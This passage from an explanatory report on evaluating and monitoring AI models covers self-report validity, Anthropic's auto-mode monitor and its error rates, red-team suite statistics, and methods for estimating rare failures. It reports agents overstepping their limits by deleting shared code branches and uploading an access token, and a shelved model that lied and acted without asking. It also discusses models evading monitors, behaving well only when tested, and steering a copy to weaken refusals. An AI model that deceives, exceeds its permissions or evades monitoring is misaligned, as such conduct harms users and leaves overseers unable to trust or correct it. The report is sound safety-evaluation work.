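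The average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. Under the bell-curve assumption, a questionnaire with that validity would correctly identify which of two models shows more of a trait about 53% of the time. For caution, the trait that matters most to a safety screen, the correlation was −0.14. Only verbosity had a clearly higher correlation, at 0.40, and even that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models.

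Contreras also had other AI models rate the samples. On one trait, roughly how responsive and helpful a model is, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. That comparison is a single result of borderline statistical significance. If it holds up, a developer that used one model to validate another's questionnaire could wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

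Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found conditions in which self-reports do predict conduct. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and conduct averaged 0.40 across three tasks, about as high as for people. When the task was in a separate conversation, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive relationship. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, apparently because the earlier answers had been influencing the conduct. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. A developer's pre-release questionnaire is always in a different conversation from the model's later work, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

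Some stated preferences do predict behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked them in separate queries where a user should donate. The two rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. But on complex, multi-step tasks, the study found no evidence that models worked harder for recipients they preferred. Asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which it would recommend, so agreement between the answers is weak evidence that a questionnaire could predict sabotage.

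Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the most direct test for screening in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models misbehaved in various situations across nine evaluations, including tests of reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task), lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They then compared ways of predicting which situations would produce the most misconduct.

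| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| The measured conduct of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it made harmful behaviour seem less common. The best predictor was in effect a base rate for each situation, taken from other models rather than from the model itself. That base rate failed in one evaluation of rule-breaking during tool use, where models differed most from one another and the correlation was −0.09. In such cases a developer has to observe the model itself.

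The validity of integrity tests against employers' records was also low, at about 0.15. An employer that fills thousands of jobs can still benefit, because a small advantage adds up over many hires, but a developer deciding on one model can't rely on that accumulation. None of the studies measured a catastrophic act. A model's reassuring answers therefore give a developer almost no reason to lower its estimate of the danger.

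### The cost of holding back a harmless model

A developer that wrongly holds back a model loses revenue, and people who would have used the model wait longer or use an older one. These harms matter, particularly if the model would have helped with something like medical research, but nobody loses a career because of a false accusation, as a wrongly dismissed employee might. The developer can also partly reverse the harm by storing the model and releasing it later if further tests clear it.

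If AI models have interests, which is disputed, deleting or retraining a harmless model might wrong it, and the developer would have to include that harm in the comparison. Storing the model unchanged would presumably harm it less than either.

If shelving a model causes only delay and lost use, the rule from the previous section can justify doing so on fairly weak evidence. Suppose that shelving a harmless model costs $1 billion and shelving a dangerous one brings a net benefit of $20 billion. The developer should then shelve any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. A flag from the invented test raises the probability above that threshold if the prior probability was at least 0.55%, so the developer can act on a flag without knowing whether the prior is 1% or 25%.

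OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

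OpenAI gave up less than the full value of a new model, because customers could continue to use GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. The improvement it gave up was also closely related to the fault. When a model can work alone for longer, people supervise it less, so deception and unauthorised actions become more dangerous.

Whether OpenAI's result was a false positive depends on what the screening was meant to find, as it did for the 85 Energy Department employees who admitted minor security lapses. If the tests were meant to detect deception, OpenAI observed it directly, which is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire or a polygraph chart. If they were meant to predict a catastrophe, nobody knows whether this model would have caused one. By not releasing it, OpenAI gave up the chance to find out, just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have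 behaved. The decision still seems reasonable, because frequent deception is reason enough to withhold a model even if it never leads to anything worse.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk if the developer's staff still use it. Jain acknowledged this when she said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### False alarms in ordinary use

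*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that developers of the most advanced models now routinely use separate classifiers to flag unsafe requests and responses. Classifiers that read text can add considerable delay and computation, and the delay affects users even when nothing is wrong.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured false alarms on ordinary work. It keeps a log of cases in which its programming agents did more than users intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. To catch such actions, Anthropic built a monitor called auto mode for Claude Code, its programming tool. The technology blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's results for the monitor's first stage and for the full system.

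| Actions tested | Error | First stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from real use | Wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of doing too much | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system produces far fewer false alarms than the first stage alone but misses more dangerous actions, as expected if it blocks only what both stages flag. On the real cases, its likelihood ratio is about 208, compared with 11 for the first stage and 5 for the hypothetical polygraph test. Even so, only 17% of its flags will be correct if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and only 2% if one in 10,000 is.

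The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 cases. By the usual formula, it could be from about 9% to 30%. Somebody had also noticed all of these cases, so the monitor may do worse on actions that are harder to notice.

The same monitor gave very different results on another set of cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 scenarios involving tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The testers varied how specific the instructions were, how much damage an action could do and how risky it was. Of 142 actions that the monitor should have blocked, it missed 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so a flag was no evidence that an action was dangerous. Flags were still correct 55% of the time, but only because 56% of the actions in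 the test were dangerous.

Another AI model labelled most of these actions, with some human checking, and the right label for an ambiguous instruction is debatable. The results still show that a monitor's error rates depend on the cases used to measure them. A company that often gives its agents vague instructions should test the monitor on its own tasks before relying on the published 0.4%.

False alarms matter less if the response to them is mild. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a job that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. If each false block ended the job, few people would use the monitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the model usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user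 has to approve actions by hand. The rule about consecutive blocks is useful because false alarms are probably not independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a legitimate task is likely to block it repeatedly, and a person can then correct the mistake.

The alternative to this monitor is asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic compared the two in several ways, including a study with 1,053 paid testers, and found that the monitor did at least as well as manual review on every measure. A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions can still be an improvement if users approve requests without reading them.

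Some false alarms do harm people. If a monitor is meant to detect users who are trying to misuse a model, each flag accuses a user of misconduct. A mistaken warning does little harm, but closing the account or reporting the user to the police requires much stronger evidence, for the same reasons that apply to employees.

### Which failures each screen can stop

Whether to test a model or monitor its actions depends on where the failures come from. The next table gives the average number of failures per billion tasks for two possible sources, assuming that a test before release catches 90% of dangerous models, a monitor stops 83% of dangerous actions, and their errors are independent.

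| Source of failures | No screen | Test only | Monitor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of a disposition that causes 100,000 failures | 1,000 | 100 | 170 | 17 |
| Errors in one task in a million, whichever model is used | 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 | 170 |

Rejecting a model does not help if every available replacement makes the same rare errors. Monitoring the model's actions is then more useful, especially if the errors are small enough that the few it misses do little damage.

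Levy and Perl also propose that a regulator set an acceptable probability for such errors and the range of situations it covers. Statistical tests would then establish whether a system meets the limit. The idea comes from aviation, where the limit for a critical function such as flight control is one failure in a billion working hours. Even a strict limit is less reassuring when a system is used on a very large scale. If a system fails once per billion tasks on average, the chance of at least one failure in a billion tasks is 63%. The method also treats failures as random accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks, so it is better suited to ordinary errors than to a disposition that appears only in situations nobody sampled.

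For a dangerous disposition, the average of 170 failures with a monitor is misleading because there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance that 17,000 get past the monitor. If a single failure would be catastrophic, 17,000 is no better than 100,000, and the developer's main protection is a test that keeps the model from being released. Adding a monitor to the test may also prevent fewer failures than the table shows. If the dangerous models that pass the test are the ones best at hiding what they do, they may evade the monitor as well. In the worst case, the monitor stops none of their actions, and the average with both screens is 100, the same as with the test alone.

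## Judging an AI model that has passed every test

Developers usually release a model after it has passed their tests, so the decision to release it rests on a clean record, meaning a series of tests in which the testers saw no misconduct. How much a clean record proves depends first on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its tasks, and that the tests are independent, so each one has the same chance p of exposing a failure whatever happened in the others. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n with probability

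(1 − p)^n.

A model that misbehaves in one task in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row and a 5% chance of passing 300.

Testers usually set an upper limit on a model's failure rate, p, by finding the rate at which n independent tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule of three therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule in a medical journal in 1983.

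| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Failures in a billion tasks at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 1 |

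Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. A developer that wants to tolerate one failure has to decide this in advance and run more tests, about 4,740 in total for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The 95% is the suite's sensitivity to a model exactly at the limit, meaning the probability that such a model would fail at least one test. The probability that the tested model is below the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on the base rate.

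### How aircraft engineers met the same limit

Safety engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

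Nobody can test a system long enough to measure a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

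Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record should mean to someone with no prior opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand. The same formula applies to tasks. A model that has passed 3,000 tests has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 tasks without a failure, but only about 1 chance in 333,000 of completing the next billion without one.

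Only very strong evidence of other kinds can justify more confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests software for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed so beforehand. A developer's past successes don't justify that belief. If a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe models, the chance that the next one is unsafe is still 1 in 22.

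A clean test record also counts for less after a repair. Fixing a fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except by running the repaired software for a long time. For the same reason, a developer that retrains a model after a failure cannot add the tests the model passes afterwards to those it passed before.

Twenty years later, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the main doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. AI developers have the same worry when one model grades another's answers. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of clean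 tests provides evidence about that kind.

### False certification by published test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Many developers use published suites of prompts for this. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes the whole suite. If that rate is above the accepted limit, a pass is a false certification.

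| Prompts in the suite | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 4.3% | 73% | 97% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench subset) | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 (hypothetical) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

The 73% figure is correct, since 0.999 to the power of 313 is 0.731. Reducing it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight suites Kaur examined has that many. The comparison wrongly treats the suites as interchangeable. The SafetyBench questions, for example, are multiple-choice, so they measure what a model knows about safety more than how it behaves.

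Suppose that one model in ten fails once per 1,000 tasks and that the others never fail. If a model passes the 313 prompts, the chance that it is one of those that fail drops only from 10% to 7.5%. If it passes 2,995, the chance drops to about 0.6%.

Kaur nonetheless argues that the suites have some value. A suite with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of falsely certifying a model that fails once in 100 tasks, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. They are therefore useful for detecting common failures, such as giving mildly harmful advice, but inadequate for rare ones, which presumably include catastrophic misconduct.

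### When a clean record outweighs a failure

Passing a suite is also evidence about which of two failure rates is the true one. Kaur compares a given rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n,

where p is the higher rate. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean record barely changes the odds. If one prompt out of the 520 produces a failure, the ratio is 1.54.

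The next table assumes that the two rates are equally likely before the test.

| Rates compared | Failures expected in 520 prompts | Chance of the higher rate after a clean record | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 5.2 or 2.6 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 or 0.5 | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 or 0.3 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 or 0.03 | 49% | 66% |

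Kaur concludes that, for a suite of 520 prompts, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence when it is below. For n prompts, this crossing point is about 0.69/n, so a larger suite lowers it and widens the range of rates in which a clean record is the stronger evidence.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is less striking than it sounds. In the top row, a model with the higher rate would have failed about five times, so seeing only one failure is reassuring, and a clean record is more so. The higher rate must be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for one failure to count against the model and a clean record to be stronger evidence in its favor.

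The comparison also has little bearing on catastrophic acts. A developer that tests for sabotage mainly wants to know whether the model would ever do it, not whether the rate is one in 1,000 tasks or one in 2,000. Kaur considers the related question of whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, and there a failure is much more informative. If testers reproduce the failure with a method that has a 1% false positive rate, its likelihood ratio is 100, while a clean record barely changes the odds.

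The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model and how much from shelving a safe one. In the earlier example of shelving a model, the developer could release it only if the odds that it was dangerous were below 1 to 20. Suppose the odds are even before testing, and a dangerous model fails on 1 in 100 prompts while a safe one fails on 1 in 200. The model must then pass 595 prompts without a failure before the developer can release it. If the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it must pass 5,987.

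### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

All these figures are for fixed lists of prompts. An expert who adapts each attempt to the model's last answer may learn more from far fewer prompts. Kaur imagines such a campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If dangerous models misbehave on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without misconduct to lower the odds as much.

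These error rates are the same as those of the invented test for leakers, and just as hypothetical. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the gap between how often the campaign breaks dangerous models and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If it broke 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would provide about as much evidence as one failed campaign with the original error rates. If it broke 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence. Developers who report only how often their attacks succeed against dangerous models leave out the rate for acceptable ones, which readers also need.

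Knowing where a fault might lie can also reduce the number of tests needed to find it. Suppose that a model deletes its logs one time in ten when it finds it has made a serious mistake, and that it finds such a mistake in one task in 10,000. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a developer would have to sample about 300,000 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Setting up the situation deliberately reduces that to 29 tests, but developers can only do this for situations they have thought of.

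The adaptive approach has two practical difficulties. A campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. A hundred attempts by one expert are therefore not a hundred independent tests. The developer must also measure how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that figure. (A later section discusses how to obtain it.)

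### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up a copy of itself on another computer, require several steps in a row. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent with the earlier steps already done. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record on the separate steps implies about the whole task.

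One example uses published tests of two Gemini models on a four-step task. Each model failed all ten attempts at every step, which is a clean record because success would have been dangerous. Each model's 40 failures imply, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing all four steps in an uninterrupted run is at most about 1 in 16,600. Evaluators would need about 61,000 runs of the whole task to establish the same limit.

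In real use, an agent can keep trying, so the risk depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%.

| After a failed step, the agent | Attempts covered by the clean record |
|---|---|
| returns to the beginning | at least 169 |
| keeps the steps it has completed | 10 |

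Suppose an agent must complete four steps, has a chance p of success at each, and makes B attempts. Its chance of finishing is roughly B × p⁴ if it has to start again after a failure and (B × p)⁴/24 if it can save its progress, provided both are small. Doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case but multiplies it by 16 in the second. Many AI agents can save files and resume work, so the second, less favourable case will often be the relevant one.

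The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each step stays below the measured limit, whatever happened in earlier steps. A shared cause of success would make that assumption false. If the agent happens on an approach that makes every step succeed in some runs, and fails in all others, the 40 clean attempts rule out only a chance above 8.8% of completing the whole task, rather than any chance above 1 in 16,600.

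The agent may also do better from a position it has reached itself than from one that evaluators prepared, or find a route that skips a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check for such differences. They cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The reduction from 61,000 runs to 40 therefore comes mostly from assumptions about how the steps combine. Evaluators could test those assumptions by also running the whole task from the beginning, as often as is practical.

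### Tests that are not independent

The prompts in a suite are rarely independent. Authors often write one request and then produce many variations on it, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A suite of 520 prompts is then worth about 153 independent ones, and a clean record gives an upper limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families themselves.

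Repeating each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the document did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That is the figure most relevant to users, because they receive individual answers.

Repeating a prompt is useful if failures occur at random, because a model that fails one time in 20 on that prompt may well pass the first try. It adds almost nothing if the outcome depends only on the prompt. A developer that runs 300 prompts ten times each should therefore not claim the failure-rate limit for 3,000 tests without checking how much the answers to the same prompt vary.

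### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for tasks like those in the test. The limit holds in use only if the developer draws the tests in proportion to what users will ask. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses nine cats for every dog measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses nine dogs for every cat measures 86%. With the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

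Testers can correct figures like these by weighting each category by its share of the model's use, provided they have tested every category well. They can easily overlook that condition when there are no failures. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 clean tests, only 30 of which involve handling money, although such tasks will make up a tenth of the model's use. The rule of three seems to give an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall failure rate. But 30 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% on tasks involving money, and therefore with nearly 1% overall.

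A system can also perform well on average but much worse for one group of people. Wiesbrock describes a hypothetical system that detects people on railway tracks and is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, it roughly meets the limit on average. To show that it meets the limit for each group, the tester needs a full set of clean tests for each.

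Published test suites do not resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This difference may not matter if the suites are meant to imitate attackers, whose requests are also unusual. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the suites.

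### Attackers who wait until testing ends

Even a representative sample covers only the testing period. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an outsider who can interfere with an AI system, for example by altering the information it receives, but waits until the system is certified. During testing, the system behaves exactly as it would if nobody could interfere with it, so any evaluator who certifies sound systems will certify this one too.

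Singh calculates the least harm that such an attacker can add. If the evaluator certifies a sound system with probability c, and the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection, the expected number of extra failures is at least

H × (v − p) × c,

where v is the failure rate under attack and p is the normal rate. The number of tests does not appear in the formula. A longer or stricter test helps only if it makes the evaluator less likely to certify sound systems.

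In an experiment with a simulated banking assistant, Singh continued each of 48 certified test histories in two ways, with an attack and without one. The assistant broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. The attacker does not have to know exactly when testing ends. In another experiment, a language model directing the attack saw only unreliable hints about whether the evaluator was still watching. On average it put the chance that testing was over at 7% while testing continued and at 74% afterwards. (A model that itself behaves well only when tested creates a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

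Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring a model after release and withdraw permission when failures accumulate. With a monitor of this kind, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, and the monitor never stopped an assistant that was not under attack. Violations fell partly because the monitor stopped work, and the assistants completed only about half their tasks. Among completed tasks, the share with a violation fell from 50% to 31%. A monitor that acts only after several failures can limit theft in small amounts, but it offers little protection if the first failure is a catastrophe.

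### Deciding which failure rate is acceptable

A developer cannot work out how many tests it needs until someone has chosen a limit. Levy and Perl want a regulator to choose it publicly before testing begins. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in return for mobility. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view in 2011. They wrote that if no feasible test can support the required figure, regulators could set a less strict one, and that this would rightly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

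This division of labour is sensible, because a laboratory has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. It also reveals limits that nobody can verify. Levy and Perl, for example, apply aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to a car's automatic braking system. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average, to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they give no figure. Under this formula, measuring a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 quintillion tests, 500 million times the 4.6 billion clean tests that would be enough if the system never failed.

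The limit is per hour, but the proposed test measures failures per image, so the limit has to be converted. If the camera takes ten images a second and a single misread image counts as a failure, the limit per image is about 3 in 100 trillion.

Levy and Perl's method avoids such numbers by assuming that the network's confidence scores follow a bell curve when the input varies slightly. The tester fits the curve to a modest sample and uses it to estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in that sample. In a check on text with typing errors, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That error is small for a system that gives stable answers about 94% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. The scores for text also often failed the statistical check for a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot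 support a formal certificate in those cases.

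## Estimating AI failures too rare to appear in tests

If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 independent tests, the rule of three implies only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The rule treats each test as a pass or fail, but language models generate words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply with the same request one time in a million. Several research teams have tried to measure such probabilities directly or to make rare failures appear sooner.

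### Forecasting from the queries that came closest to failing

Jones and colleagues start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Two queries that both get refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 50 and one in a billion.

Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling would take too long, so the team mostly calculated them instead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the chance that the model will write that sentence. The team could therefore calculate how likely each query was to produce one specific sentence of harmful instructions, even if the sentence never appeared.

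A larger deployment includes more extreme queries. To forecast how extreme, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. By extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores from many kinds of data follow a simple pattern: the score that one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it.

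On the original scale, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
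|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Measurement errors have a larger effect on the forecast the further the line is extended. If the second measurement were 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 340.

The total risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

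### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates. They repeated these questions under about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job.

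The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 queries and mostly covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The next table converts the average errors into factors, where 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last column gives the errors for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error | Error with a bell curve |
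|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of the harmful sentence appearing at least once | 20 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 11 | 12,500 |

The bell curve also underestimated the highest probability of the harmful sentence 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. Levy and Perl fit their bell curve to a different quantity, but the result is a reason to distrust any estimate of rare failures that relies on the distribution of ordinary ones.

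Forecasts of the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The small errors for misaligned answers are less impressive than they look, because the bell curve's forecasts were almost as accurate. The error rose to a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

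A model can give harmful instructions in many ways besides one specific sentence, so in a smaller experiment, the team sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that deployment would be no worse than the test.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so a developer that expects a billion queries would need to test a million to stay within that range. The study also drew its test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The line can only extend a trend already present in the ten highest test scores. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain trigger, and none of the 1,000 test queries contains it, those scores will not reflect the risk.

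### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model answers a query harmfully, whatever the answer's wording. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, one of the suites discussed in the previous section. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

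To avoid taking so many samples, the team used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester makes an unsafe copy of the model, samples from the copy, and corrects for how much more readily the copy misbehaves. For a given query, let p(x) be the probability that the original gives answer x, let q(x) be the same probability for the copy, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The original's failure rate is

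Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. The left side is the average of h over the original's answers. The right side is an average over the copy's answers in which each harmful answer has a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, the copy does so half the time, and both give the various harmful answers in the same proportions. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples the copy produces about 250 harmful answers, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who sampled the original 500 times instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

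Angell and colleagues make the copy by activation steering. They record the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, find the average difference, and partly remove it as the model writes, which weakens its tendency to refuse. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, p and q are equal for every token, so the weight stops changing.

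This method estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), on 20 harmless queries each.

The method was checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is a weak check at the lowest rates because a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear only once on average. The comparison also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failures, which are the queries where a developer would most need the method.

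### When the weights become unstable

With k samples, the variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × [Σ p(x)² × h(x)/q(x) − μ²],

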